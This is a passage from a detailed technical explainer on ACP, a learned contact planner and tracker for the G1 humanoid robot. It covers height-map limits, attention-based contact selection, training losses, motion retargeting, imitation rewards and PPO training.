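The Orin NX also runs the rest of ACP, whereas MGMT needed a second computer, a Jetson Thor on the robot's back, to generate movements. Running everything on one computer is useful but not unique to ACP. *Omnidirectional Humanoid Locomotion on Stairs via Unsafe Stepping Penalty* (2026) also describes a G1 that runs its height mapping and learned controller on a single computer.

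The planner and tracker sample this fine map only at points 10 centimetres apart. The planner's area contains nearly 1,800 map cells, but its scan has only 187 points. A rung 3 centimetres thick can be clear in the map and still fall between two rows of points. The points move with the robot, so the planner's training has to allow for the same rung appearing in one scan and being absent from the next.

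The finer map still helps because it makes heights more accurate at the points the networks read. With 10-centimetre cells, a 3-centimetre-thick rung would look at least 10 centimetres wide, and the robot could place a foot beside it.

### What one height per cell leaves out

Because the map cannot hold both a tabletop and the floor beneath it, a table looks the same as a solid block. The robot could plan a contact on top of the table, but the map doesn't show the space underneath. A low ceiling would also look like a block if the scanner detected it. Ordinary ceilings don't cause this problem, because the scanner's view rises only 7 degrees above the horizontal. Three metres away, the top of that view is less than 1.6 metres above the floor. Being able to crawl across a box therefore doesn't mean that ACP can crawl through narrow spaces.

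The map can show a ladder's rungs separately only if the ladder leans. Rungs 25 centimetres apart along a ladder at 60 degrees to the ground are 12.5 centimetres apart when seen from above, so each has its own cells. On a vertical ladder, all the rungs would share the same cells, and the map would keep only the highest one it had recorded. The ladders in ACP's training lean at 50 to 65 degrees.

Overhead holds are difficult for a related reason. A bar above the robot would hide the floor below it in the map, but the robot needs the map to show both so that it can jump up to the bar and come down again. He and colleagues acknowledge that overhead contacts, hanging and handling objects will need a fuller three-dimensional representation.

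*Gallant* (Ben, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the space around the robot into small cubes, or voxels, which can record a table and the floor under it separately. At ACP's resolution, covering the same area as ACP's map to a height of 2 metres would take about 1.3 million voxels instead of 20,000 cells, so a practical system would need larger cubes or a smaller area. *ADAPT* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the height map and adds a second, vertical map of the distance to obstacles, which shows where the robot has room to pass.

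Ongan and colleagues, who include ACP's co-lead author Chong Zhang, trained a policy that takes laser points directly as input instead of a map. It uses memory to combine sightings of thin bars over time. A real humanoid with hooks for hands jumped up to a set of monkey bars, swung along them and jumped down in 14 of 15 trials. A robot using a separately trained policy ducked under bars 2 centimetres thick in all ten passes. Each policy covers far fewer skills than ACP, but both handle structures that ACP's height map cannot represent.

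## How the planner chooses contact points

When the G1 stands at the foot of a ladder, most points in its height scan lie on the floor, and only a few lie on rungs that could support a hand or foot. The planner uses attention to pick out those few points and match them to parts of the body.

### Inputs and outputs

The planner has 939 input numbers at each control step:

| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
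| Proprioception over the last five steps | 5 × 75 = 375 |
| Goal command | 3 |
| Height scan: 17 × 11 = 187 points with three coordinates each | 561 |

The scan extends 80 centimetres in front of and behind the robot's centre, and 50 centimetres to each side. The grid moves with the robot, so the points' horizontal coordinates relative to the robot stay the same and only their heights change.

For each of the nine body parts, the planner outputs a contact position and a yes-or-no flag for whether that part will make a new contact within 1.5 seconds. A foot already on the floor counts only if it lifts and lands again, so the correct plan for a robot standing still at its goal contains no new contacts, even though both feet are carrying its weight.

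The planner chooses only the next contact for each body part. For example, a plan can include the left foot's next step but not the step after it.

### How attention works

Attention gives each of many inputs a weight and then adds the inputs up according to their weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the version that most networks now use. (Their paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.)

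Each input has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key is for comparison, and the value is what the input contributes to the result. A third list, the query, represents what is relevant at the moment. The network multiplies the query and a key number by number and adds up the products, which gives a high score if the two match well. It then turns the scores into weights:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \mathbf{o} = \sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

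Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the query, $\mathbf{k}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the key and value of input $i$, $d$ is the length of the query, $s_i$ is the score, $\alpha_i$ is the weight and $\mathbf{o}$ is the output. The middle formula, known as softmax, makes the weights positive and add up to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with $d$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, one input could take almost all the weight, and training would hardly be able to change that.

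Suppose there are only three terrain points, one on the floor, one at the edge of a box and one in the middle of its top, and their scores are 0, 2 and 1. Their weights are then 9%, 67% and 24%, so the output consists mostly of the edge point's value.

During training, the network learns how to compute the queries, keys and values. It usually makes several comparisons in parallel, called heads, each with its own way of computing the three lists.

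### From a side effect to an output

Attention-based map encoding (AME), published by He and colleagues in *Science Robotics* in 2025, applied this to walking. Each point of the height map supplied a key and a value, and the robot's proprioception supplied the query. The output, a list of 64 numbers, summarised the terrain for the part of the network that moved the joints. The researchers used RL to train the whole network at once, with rewards for goals such as following a commanded speed and not falling.

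The attention weights came to focus on upcoming footholds without any labels, and they reflected both which footholds were possible and what the user wanted. When a robot on a narrow beam received a command to turn, the weights stayed on the beam rather than moving to the ground beside it. The 2025 paper already compared the attention module to a contact planner and the rest of the network to a controller that carries out the plan.

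The comparison was loose, because the weights in AME only help with a later prediction and have no right answer themselves. *Pointer networks* use almost the same calculation, but their weights are the prediction itself, so each choice can be right or wrong. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020), a paper on predicting edits to computer programs, draws this distinction.

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) arrived at the method in *Pointer Networks* in much the same way as the ETH group. They had trained a network to find the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex polygon that encloses them all. They found that the network's attention weights were already concentrated on the right corners, so they used those weights as the output. With 50 points, the share of completely correct polygons rose from 38.9% to 72.6%.

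For each body part, ACP assigns weights to the 187 terrain points to predict where that part will touch. These weights can be compared during training with a contact that actually happened, and a person can read them as a plan.

It also changes what the rest of the controller receives. AME passed on a blend of terrain features, which could contain any information that proved useful in RL training. ACP's tracker gets coordinates and its own smaller height scan, so it can't use anything else the planner extracts from the larger scan.

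### One decision, step by step

Suppose that the robot is standing in front of a ladder and the goal is on the platform above.

The planner first computes a description of each of the 187 points. Two layers of small filters, each covering 5 by 5 points, run over the grid of heights and produce 48 numbers per point. Together they cover 9 by 9 points, so a description can depend on terrain up to 40 centimetres away in each direction. This is enough to distinguish a thin raised bar from the edge of a wide platform. A separate layer turns each point's coordinates into another 16 numbers, which carry information about whether the point is within reach. The planner combines these 64 numbers into a list of 96, from which it computes the keys and values.

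The filters are the same everywhere on the grid, so if training adjusts them to respond to a rung in front of the robot's left hand, they respond the same way to a rung on the right. An ordinary network that takes all 939 numbers at once has to learn this response separately for each place, which may be one reason such a network did worse on new terrain in the simulated tests.

To summarise the surroundings, a small network reduces each scanned point's description to 64 numbers. For each of the 64, the planner keeps only the highest value across the scan. This summary can show that a ladder is nearby, but it contains little information about where the ladder is.

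Zhang and colleagues had added a similar summary to AME-2. In *Global-Local Attention Decomposition for Terrain Encoding in Humanoid Perceptive Locomotion*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that it helps because a query based only on proprioception contains no information about the surrounding terrain. A robot may have the same joint angles when standing in front of a staircase as in front of a ladder. It would then use the same query for both, although it needs only its feet for the staircase and also needs its hands for the ladder.

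The planner joins the terrain summary to the 375 numbers of proprioception and the three of the goal command, for a total of 442. A three-layer network compresses these to 96 numbers that describe the situation as a whole and are the same for every part of the body.

**Making nine queries.** The left hand and the right knee need different contacts in the same situation, so the planner has to turn the shared list into nine different queries. It uses feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, which multiplies each number in a list by one factor and adds another:

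$$\mathbf{q}_b = \boldsymbol{\gamma}_b \odot \mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\beta}_b$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the shared list, $\mathbf{q}_b$ is the query for body part $b$, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The factors $\boldsymbol{\gamma}_b$ and shifts $\boldsymbol{\beta}_b$ have 96 numbers each. A small network computes them from the body embedding, a learned list of 96 numbers that represents the body part.

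Perez, Strub and colleagues developed the method in *FiLM* (2017) to answer questions about pictures of simple objects. The question determined the factors and shifts, which altered how a second network processed the picture. A factor of zero switches a feature off, and a negative factor reverses it. Perez and colleagues point out that adding the question to the second network's input would shift the features but not scale them.

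In ACP, FiLM's factors and shifts depend on the body part instead of a question. If one of the 96 shared numbers reflected how far the robot leans forward, for example, FiLM could make it count heavily for the hands and not at all for the pelvis. The embeddings don't change after training, so each body part keeps the same factors and shifts on any terrain, and all variation from moment to moment comes from the shared numbers.

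**Comparing queries with terrain.** The planner compares each query with all 187 keys in 32 heads. After a learned mixing of all 96 numbers, each head works with only three of them, so a single head can make only a simple comparison. Each head produces its own weights, which must then be merged into one set per body part. He and colleagues do not say how this is done, but the likely method is a plain average, the default in the attention module of PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library. The planner's parameter count fits that module exactly. With averaging, a point can get a very high weight only if most heads give it a high weight.

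The planner chooses the point with the highest weight as the target. For the left hand, this might be a point on the fourth rung, and for the right foot, a point on the first.

**Deciding whether a contact is due.** Softmax weights always add up to one, so some point always has the highest weight, even for an elbow that isn't going to touch anything. The planner therefore uses a contact flag to decide separately whether the body part should make contact. Another network computes a probability from the body part's 96-number attention output and the 64-number terrain summary. If the probability is above 0.5, the planner sends the target to the tracker.

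This flag network is the largest part of the planner, with 608,257 of the 786,993 parameters (77%), calculated from the layer sizes. The remaining 178,736 parameters handle reading the terrain and choosing where to make contact. The paper doesn't explain why the flag network is so much larger than the rest. One possible reason is that all nine body parts share it, and it has no direct input for the joint angles, the goal or the name of the body part. It has to infer whatever it needs to know about these from which terrain the attention picked up.

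The planner makes its nine decisions in parallel, each without using the results of the others, so it could send both hands to the same spot or choose a foothold that is out of reach once the hand has moved. A classical planner would check for such conflicts. ACP's choices fit together only because all nine are based on the same description of the situation and because the planner was trained on combinations of contacts that had worked. If two choices conflict, the next plan, a fiftieth of a second later, can correct one of them.

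### Why the planner picks a measured point

The planner could instead output three free coordinates for each contact. This would be simpler and would not restrict the target to a grid, but nothing would ensure that the target lies on a surface.

A network trained to predict coordinates by minimising squared error tends towards the average of the possible answers. Suppose the hand took one rung in half of the training runs and the next rung up, 25 centimetres further along the ladder, in the other half. The prediction with the smallest squared error is halfway between the two rungs, where there is nothing to hold. Weights over terrain points can represent both options, with one peak on each rung, and choosing the point with the highest weight selects one of them.

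Vinyals and colleagues made a similar case for pointer networks. They argued that a network that outputs coordinates is not restricted to the given points, and that its predictions become blurry over long sequences.

ACP's software can also blend several of the highest-weighted points into one target. This could make the position more precise on a flat surface, but on a ladder it could blend points from two rungs and place the target in the air between them. In all the measured tests, He and colleagues used only the highest-weighted point, so every target was a point in the height scan.

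A point in the scan may still be a bad place for a hand or foot, because it is too close to an edge or the map is wrong there. Restricting the planner to measured points only rules out targets that aren't in the scan, so it has to learn during training to avoid the bad points that are.

It is also unclear how much limiting the planner to 187 points contributes to ACP's results. He and colleagues compared the attention-based planner with an ordinary network, but both pick from the same points, so the comparison measures the benefit of attention. They did not test a version with free coordinates.

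### What the weights should look like

Training the weights requires a correct answer for each body part, which is the place where that part made its next contact in a successful run. The training program looks this up after the run ends. The contact rarely falls exactly on one of the 187 points, so a rule has to convert its location into weights.

The simplest rule, giving all the weight to the nearest grid point, would treat a 10-centimetre miss as just as wrong as a one-metre miss. It would also fail on a ladder, where the nearest point as seen from above may be on the floor below the rung.

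He and colleagues instead spread the weight around the contact with a Gaussian, or bell curve, in three dimensions:

$$p^*_{b,i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{p}^*_b\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_a^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{187}\exp\left(-\lVert \mathbf{h}_j - \mathbf{p}^*_b\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_a^2\right)}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}^*_b$ is the true contact position of body part $b$, $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the position of scan point $i$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the straight-line 3D distance between them. The bandwidth $\sigma_a$, 0.1 metres, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The denominator makes the 187 target weights $p^*_{b,i}$ add up to one.

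With this bandwidth, the top half of the formula gives the following values for a hand contact on a rung half a metre above the floor:

| Scan point | Distance from the contact | Weight before normalising |
|---|---|---|
| On the rung | 5 cm | 0.88 |
| Further along the rung | 20 cm | 0.14 |
| On the floor directly below | 50 cm | 0.000004 |

If only horizontal distance counted, the floor point would have a distance of zero and a weight of 1, more than either point on the rung, so the planner would learn to aim for the floor.

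A real scan can easily produce this situation. If the robot is turned about 14 degrees away from the ladder, the scan point horizontally closest to the hand contact may be on the floor, 3 centimetres away, while the closest point on the rung is 8 centimetres away. If height were ignored, the floor point would have a weight of 0.96 and the rung point 0.73. Including height lowers the floor point's weight to about 0.000004 and leaves the rung point's unchanged.

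ACP centres the curve on the true contact, not on the nearest grid point. *Joint COCO and Mapillary Workshop at ICCV 2019 Keypoint Detection Challenge Track* (2020), which covers locating body joints in photographs, reports that rounding the position to the grid before drawing the curve makes the training targets inaccurate and can make the trained network worse. In ACP, a contact halfway between two grid points on the same surface gives them equal weight, so the target still shows that the contact was between them.

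The top weight depends on the terrain. On a broad flat surface, even a grid point exactly at the contact gets only about 16% of the total weight, because each of its four nearest neighbours gets nearly 10% and the points beyond them share the rest. On a rung with a single row of points, the point at the contact gets about 40%. A low top weight may therefore reflect a large surface with many suitable contact points rather than uncertainty about where to make contact.

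### The two-part loss

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. ACP's planner has one part for where the contacts should be and another for whether they are due:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{where}} = -\frac{1}{\max(K,1)}\sum_{(n,b)\,\in\,\mathcal{K}}\ \sum_{i} p^*_{n,b,i}\ln\alpha_{n,b,i}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{whether}} = -\frac{1}{9N}\sum_{n,\,b}\ln P_{n,b}$$

The total loss is the sum of the two.

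$N$ is the number of recorded moments that the program uses at once. $n$ indexes these moments, $b$ the nine body parts and $i$ the scan points. $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of $K$ cases in which a body part made a new contact within 1.5 seconds. $p^*_{n,b,i}$ is the target weight from the Gaussian, and $\alpha_{n,b,i}$ is the planner's weight. $P_{n,b}$ is the probability that the planner gave to what happened. If it predicted a contact with probability $\hat c$, $P_{n,b}$ is $\hat c$ when the contact followed and $1-\hat c$ when it didn't.

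The first part compares the two sets of weights. Suppose only two points matter and their target weights are 0.87 and 0.13. If the planner gives these weights, the loss is 0.39, the lowest possible value. If it swaps them, the loss is 1.79. The sum leaves out body parts with no upcoming contact, because they have no correct contact point. The "max" only prevents division by zero when there are no contacts.

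The second part does the same for the flags. When a contact follows, a predicted probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and one of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The penalty applies to all nine body parts at every moment, so the planner also learns when a hand should stay free.

The two parts of the loss count equally. The flag part doesn't correct for body parts that seldom touch anything. If elbow contacts are rare in the training data, the planner can keep its loss low by nearly always giving them a probability below the 0.5 threshold. He et al. measured how far real contacts landed from the planned ones, but they don't report how often the flags were right for each body part.

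The flag's loss also trains the attention weights, because the flag network uses the attention output. When a body part has no upcoming contact, this is the only loss that trains its weights. They can then take whatever values best help the flag network predict no contact, so a map of the weights can be read as a contact plan only when the flag is on.

ACP's training loss applies to the weights before the planner picks the highest one, so gradients don't need to pass through that all-or-nothing choice. Fu and colleagues' network also discards most terrain features partway through, keeping the 32 with the highest scores, but it has no labels for them, so it needs a different solution. During training, they add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation to compute the gradients.

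### How precise a 10-centimetre grid can be

Since each target is a scan point, the spacing of the points limits how precisely the planner can place a contact. *KeyPosS* (2023), a method for locating facial landmarks, puts the theoretical error of picking the best grid cell at half the cell size, which for ACP is 5 centimetres in each horizontal direction. An ideal contact in the middle of four scan points is 7.1 centimetres from each of them. On a flat surface, the average distance from the ideal contact to the nearest scan point is 3.8 centimetres.

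This hardly matters on a stair or a box, but small supports are harder because at least one scan point has to land on them. In the 2025 work on walking, He and colleagues therefore made the stepping stones larger than 10 centimetres for a map with 10-centimetre spacing.

Ladder rungs break that rule. If the robot faces a ladder squarely, a rung 3 centimetres thick has only about a 30% chance of lying under a row of scan points. If the robot turns 6 degrees, a metre-long rung slants across more than 10 centimetres of the grid, so it passes under at least one row, and two or three points usually land on it.

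A missed rung also affects the training targets. The formula always distributes a total weight of one, even if no scan point is close to the true contact. If the nearest point is on the next rung, 25 centimetres away, its weight before normalising is only 0.04, but this is about 12,000 times the weight of a floor point half a metre below the contact. After normalising, the next rung gets almost all the weight, so the planner learns from a target one rung off. The paper doesn't give the thickness of the training rungs or count such cases, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

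Because the grid moves with the robot, the target can also drift over the ground. At half a metre per second, the robot and its scan advance 1 centimetre per control step. If the planner keeps choosing the same grid point, the target slides forward at that speed until a neighbouring point gets a higher weight, and then it jumps back 10 centimetres. The planner has no memory of earlier targets with which to smooth out this motion.

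A finer scan would reduce these errors. Fu and colleagues, who also work with a G1, sample the same 1.6 by 1.0 metre area at 5-centimetre spacing, which gives 693 points, and condense them into a 17 by 11 grid of descriptions. The finer spacing makes thin supports harder to miss, and the condensing keeps the attention calculation small. To aim more precisely as well, ACP would need more closely spaced output points or a small correction added to the chosen point.

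The tracker currently makes the final adjustment of a few centimetres to each contact position. During training, it receives contact positions with random errors of up to 10 centimetres, the spacing of the grid, in each coordinate. It therefore has to learn to treat each target as approximate and find the actual support using its own height scan and readings from the robot's joints.

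## How the tracker learns to carry out contacts from 13 minutes of motion

The tracker has to turn nine approximate contact points into whole-body movement, but those points don't specify how to shift weight or swing a leg over an edge. It learns how to do this in simulation with the help of 13.2 minutes of reference motion, or 39,600 postures at 50 steps a second.

### Where the motion comes from

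| Skill | Source | Kind of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs and ladders, sitting down | Mixamo | Animations of human movement |
| Walking, getting up | LAFAN | Motion capture of people |
| Climbing boxes | OmniRetarget | Human movement already fitted to the G1 |
| Vaulting | Kimodo | Output of a motion generator |
| Stepping stones, beams and other sparse terrain | An existing walking policy | Movement of a robot |

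Mixamo is Adobe's online library of character animations, and LAFAN is a motion-capture collection from the games company Ubisoft. OmniRetarget (2025) is a method for fitting human movement to robots while preserving contact with objects and terrain. Kimodo (2026) is a model that generates human movement on request.

Only part of the 13.2 minutes of motion that ACP learned from was recorded from people. A model generated the vaults, although such models usually learn from recordings themselves. The clips for sparse terrain came from a policy that He and colleagues attribute to the work of Fu and colleagues, who used RL to train G1 robots to follow commanded walking speeds, so on stepping stones ACP started out by copying another learned controller. WATTBA reports that the robot learned from 13.2 minutes of recordings of moving people, an understandable error because the main text of the paper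 refers to "human motion data" and a "motion-capture corpus", and only the supplement lists the sources. The supplement doesn't divide the 13.2 minutes among the skills, so the share of recorded human movement is unknown.

The clips belong to 123 terrain configurations. If each has one clip, the average clip lasts about 6.4 seconds. The terrain for some skills varies little. The ladders lean at 50 or 60 degrees and all have the same rung spacing. The vaulting walls all have the same height and thickness.

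*Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* describes how MGMT's developers started with even less, about 5 minutes of motion, and enlarged it to about an hour by changing the obstacles and adjusting the movements to fit. ACP's developers made no altered copies and relied on a later stage of training for variety.

### Fitting a human movement to the robot

Retargeting means finding robot postures that preserve the important parts of a human movement. A robot can't just copy a person's joint angles, because its limbs have different proportions and its joints have different ranges. The same angles could put a hand beside the rung or a foot under the floor.

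The ETH group's program first converts motions from different sources into a common format, which records the body's overall position and the positions of landmarks such as the knees and hands. It then rescales the movement in space. If a person 1.75 metres tall reaches up to 2 metres, for example, scaling by height alone would put the hand of the 1.3-metre robot at about 1.5 metres. The program also puts all clips on a common time scale.

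Next, the program solves an inverse kinematics problem for each frame, which means that it looks for the joint angles that put the parts of the body in the desired places. He and colleagues describe the problem in words. A standard way to write it is

$$\min_{x_t}\ \sum_k w_k\lVert \mathbf{p}_k(x_t)-\mathbf{p}_k^{\text{human}}\rVert^2+\sum_l v_l\,\phi_l(x_t)^2+\lambda\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

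$x_t$ is the robot's posture in frame $t$, including its position in space. The first sum measures how far the robot's landmarks (hips, knees, ankles, toes, shoulders, elbows, hands, chest and head) are from the rescaled human ones. In the second sum, $\phi_l$ is the angle between a limb segment of the robot and the same segment of the person. The weights $w_k$, $v_l$ and $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

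The last term keeps each posture close to the previous one. A hand can often reach the same point with the elbow up or down, and without this term the solution could jump from one to the other between frames.

The program also has to satisfy hard limits. Every joint must stay within its range, and the feet must not go below the ground. For movements among obstacles, the program enforces minimum distances so that the robot's body doesn't pass through boxes, stairs or rungs. If a person bends a hip further than the robot can, the program allows an error in the knee's position.

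The program then goes through the clip and records which of the nine body parts touch something, what they touch and where. The box-climbing and vaulting clips already fitted the G1, so they needed only this labelling. The program did neither step for the sparse-terrain clips, probably because the simulator could record the walking policy's contacts directly.

The method checks geometry but not forces, so a retargeted climb can avoid every collision and still require more grip or balance than the robot has. Zhang, Haener and colleagues (2026) argue that retargeting based only on geometry inevitably introduces errors, such as sliding feet and ground penetration, that worsen the policies trained on it. Their alternative also enforces the laws of motion and uses measured forces between people's feet and the ground to work out when each contact occurs.

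ACP's limits rule out some of these errors, particularly penetration, but He and colleagues list no rule against sliding. MGMT's developers guarded against such errors by training a policy to imitate the retargeted clips in a physics simulation, then using the policy's movements as their data. The ACP paper describes no such step, so ACP's tracker has to find a physically possible version of each movement during training.

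### The tracker network

The tracker is a plain network with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units between its 468 inputs and 23 outputs. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a function called ELU. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones into the range from −1 to 0. Without it, the network could compute only a linear formula, however many layers it had.

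Counting one weight for each connection and one constant for each unit gives the size of the network:

$$(468\cdot512+512)+(512\cdot256+256)+(256\cdot128+128)+(128\cdot23+23)=407{,}319$$

At four bytes per number, this takes up about 1.6 megabytes, less than many photographs. The first layer accounts for 59% of it.

MGMT's tracker also receives 79 numbers that describe the reference motion: the speed and rotation of the body, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of nine points on the body. ACP's tracker receives neither these numbers nor a clock showing how far into a clip it is. It has to infer from the robot's recent posture, the terrain, the goal and the contact points whether, for example, the robot is about to step off a ladder or still has two rungs to climb.

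### Copying a movement the policy never receives

The first training stage has no planner, so the training program takes the correct contact points from each clip and gives them to the tracker in the format the planner will later use. It also builds the terrain to match the clip, so the simulated ladder has a rung wherever the hand in the clip reaches one. The goal command also comes from the clip and points to where the reference body will be 0.5 to 1.5 seconds later.

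The tracker earns reward at every step for resembling the clip. The following terms and weights apply:

| Comparison with the clip | Weight |
|---|---|
| Position and orientation of the base, a reference point in the pelvis | 3 |
| Speed and rotation of the base | 1 |
| Joint angles | 2.5 |
| Joint speeds | 0.5 |
| Positions of the nine contact parts, relative to the base | 2 |
| Positions of the nine contact parts, relative to the surroundings | 1 |
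| Which of the nine parts are touching something | 5 |

The reward for the base, including its weight, is

$$3\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}^*\rVert^2}{0.5^2}-\theta^2\right)$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the position of the robot's base in metres, $\mathbf{r}^*$ is its position in the clip, and $\theta$ is the difference in orientation in radians. This term keeps the robot moving along the same path as the reference. A robot 10 centimetres off course and turned 0.2 radians (11 degrees) too far still gets 2.77 of the possible 3 points, while one that is half a metre off gets at most 1.10. (The position part doesn't count while the reference is almost stationary.)

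For the joints, the reward is

$$2.5\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{23}(q_j-q_j^*)^2\right)$$

with $q_j$ the angle of joint $j$ and $q_j^*$ its angle in the clip. This encourages the coordination of the original movement, such as a bent knee or a raised elbow. It is fairly lenient. If every joint is 11 degrees off, the robot still receives about 80% of the points.

The third formula scores contact itself:

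$$\frac{5}{9}\sum_{b=1}^{9}c_b\,(2c_b^{\text{ref}}-1)$$

Here $c_b$ is 1 if body part $b$ is touching something and 0 otherwise, and $c_b^{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding value in the clip. A correct contact adds 0.56 points, an unwanted one subtracts 0.56, and a part that touches nothing scores zero. A robot on a ladder with both hands and both feet in place gets 2.22 points. If it also leans a knee on a rung, it gets 1.67.

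This term has the largest weight, but it can't dominate the total, because a robot seldom has all nine parts in contact. With four correct contacts, a perfect copy of the clip earns 12.2 points. The base and joints account for 7 of these, and the positions of the nine contact parts account for 3. The program compares those positions with the clip at every moment, even while a hand or foot is in the air. The contact labels account for the remaining 2.2 points, or 18% of the total.

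The first stage's reward is mostly that of ordinary imitation. WATTBA misses this when it says the system mainly extracted from the recordings where hands and feet land. Apart from the contact-label term, the imitation rewards are nearly the same as MGMT's, with identical weights. The important difference is in the tracker's inputs. During training, the reference motion determines how much reward an action earns, and actions that earn more become more likely in similar situations. The reward isn't needed after training, so the network can move in the ways it has learned without being given the reference motion.

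The reward depends only weakly on where a contact lands. If a hand takes the rung above the intended one, 25 centimetres away, the contact-label term still gives full marks, because it requires only that the hand touch something with a vertical force of at least 1 newton (about the weight of 100 grams). The two position terms together fall by only 0.18 points. Holding the wrong rung would also change some joint angles, which would lower the reward a little more, but missing the ladder altogether would lower it by 0.56 points at once. Much of the pressure for accuracy therefore has to come from later consequences, such as a fall or a posture that no longer matches the clip. The later stages add a reward for reaching the points that the planner chooses.

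Other terms subtract points for movements that could damage a real robot or fail on it. The largest routine one is for jerky commands:

$$-0.1\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_t-\mathbf{a}_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of 23 outputs at step $t$. If every output changes by 0.1, which moves each joint's target by 1.4 degrees, the penalty is 0.023 points. If every output changes by 1, it is 2.3 points, almost as much as the whole reward for joint angles. A joint that goes a tenth of a radian past its soft limit costs a full point. There are smaller penalties for high torque, excessive joint speed and sudden acceleration of the nine contact parts.

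### Starting at the end of the clip

Even with a reward at every step, a simulated robot starting at the foot of a ladder would fall off many times before it got near the top, so it would hardly ever practise the end of the climb. He and colleagues therefore had the robot practise the end first. At first, each episode, or attempt, starts 90% of the way through a clip. The simulator places the robot in roughly the reference's posture at that moment, perhaps with its hands already on the platform, and the tracker has to complete the movement.

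If the episode reaches the 99% mark, the next one starts 5 percentage points earlier in the clip; otherwise it starts 5 points later. The robot first learns to get off the ladder, then to climb the last rung and get off, and so on back to the ground. Each new piece ends in a situation that the tracker has already practised.

Moving the start from 90% of the movement to its beginning takes 18 more successes than failures. The rule also adjusts to the difficulty of the movement. At a success rate of 80%, the start moves earlier by an average of 3 percentage points per episode and reaches the beginning after about 30 episodes. At a success rate below one half, it drifts towards the end, where the task is shorter. If the robot keeps failing a vault, the start therefore stays near the difficult moment until the tracker improves.

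He and his colleagues call this Curriculum State Initialization. They did not test the tracker without it, so how much it contributed to the result is unknown. The second stage drops it and starts episodes at random points in the clips.

The simulator takes the starting posture from the clip but changes each joint angle by up to 0.2 radians and raises the body by up to 5 centimetres, so the robot often begins with a slight drop or a hand out of place. It also gives each simulated robot different physical properties. The torso may be 2 kilograms lighter or 4 kilograms heavier than the real one, the contact friction ranges from 0.3 to 1.2, and the joint-control gains vary by 10% either way. Commands can arrive up to 20 milliseconds late.

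Sensor errors change from step to step. Joint speeds may be wrong by 1.5 radians (86 degrees) a second, and the tracker's terrain heights by 10 centimetres. A policy that relied on a single reading would do badly. The five-step history of proprioception helps because it gives the tracker several readings of the same movement.

### How practice changes the network

The tracker learns through a customised version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017. PPO alternates between collecting experience and updating the network. In the first stage, each graphics processor simulates 12,000 robots for 24 control steps, just under half a second. This gives each processor 288,000 steps, or 96 minutes of robot experience, about seven times the length of all the reference motion. PPO goes through this batch five times, in eight portions each time,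 making 40 updates. It then discards the batch and collects a new one. The whole stage takes about a day on three processors.

During training, the policy adds some randomness to its outputs so that the robots try different actions and can find better ones. One robot may lift its foot slightly higher than usual and another slightly lower, and PPO has to determine which variation helped.

The immediate reward isn't enough for this, because a badly placed foot may cause a fall a second later. PPO therefore uses a second network, the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic estimates how much reward the robot can expect from its current situation onwards. Each time step into the future reduces the value of a reward by 1%, so a point one second ahead counts for 0.61 and a point ten seconds ahead for less than 0.01. A single reward at the top of a long ladder would have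 almost no effect on the robot's first step, which is a good reason to reward it for following the clip on the way up.

After each step, the program compares the outcome with the critic's estimate:

$$\delta_t = r_t + 0.99\,V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step, and $V_t$ and $V_{t+1}$ are the critic's estimates before and after it. The program multiplies the weighted points by the length of a step, 0.02 seconds, so 12 points become a reward of 0.24. If the critic's estimate was 20 before the step and 20.4 after it, $\delta_t$ is 0.24 + 0.99 × 20.4 − 20 = 0.436, which means the action went better than expected. PPO adds up these differences from this step onward, giving later ones less weight, to get the advantage, $A$.

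A positive advantage makes an action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The danger is that one lucky batch changes the policy so much that it loses skills it already had. PPO limits this by maximising the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the robot tried it, and "clip" restricts a number to the given range. With an advantage of 2, the score rises as the action becomes more likely, until $\rho$ reaches 1.2 and the score 2.4. Beyond that the score stays at 2.4, so this action gives the algorithm no reason to change the policy further. The program also lowers the learning rate when the policy is changing too quickly and raises it when the changes are very small.

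The critic can use information unavailable on a real robot, because only the actor has to run there. In the first stage it has 353 inputs, including noise-free proprioception, the larger height scan of 187 points and the exact speed of the base, which the G1 has no sensor to measure directly. The critic also receives the reference motion, which consists of the 52 numbers for the body and joints, the positions of the nine contact parts and nine flags for which of them are touching something.

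The critic needs the reference motion because the reward depends on it. Two robots in the same posture may be following different clips, one about to turn and the other about to walk on, so the same step forward would earn them different rewards. Without the reference, the critic would predict an average, and training would credit or blame the actor's action for a difference it hadn't caused. With the reference, the critic can predict the reward more accurately, so the advantage depends more on the action.

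## Learning to plan contacts and going beyond the demonstrations

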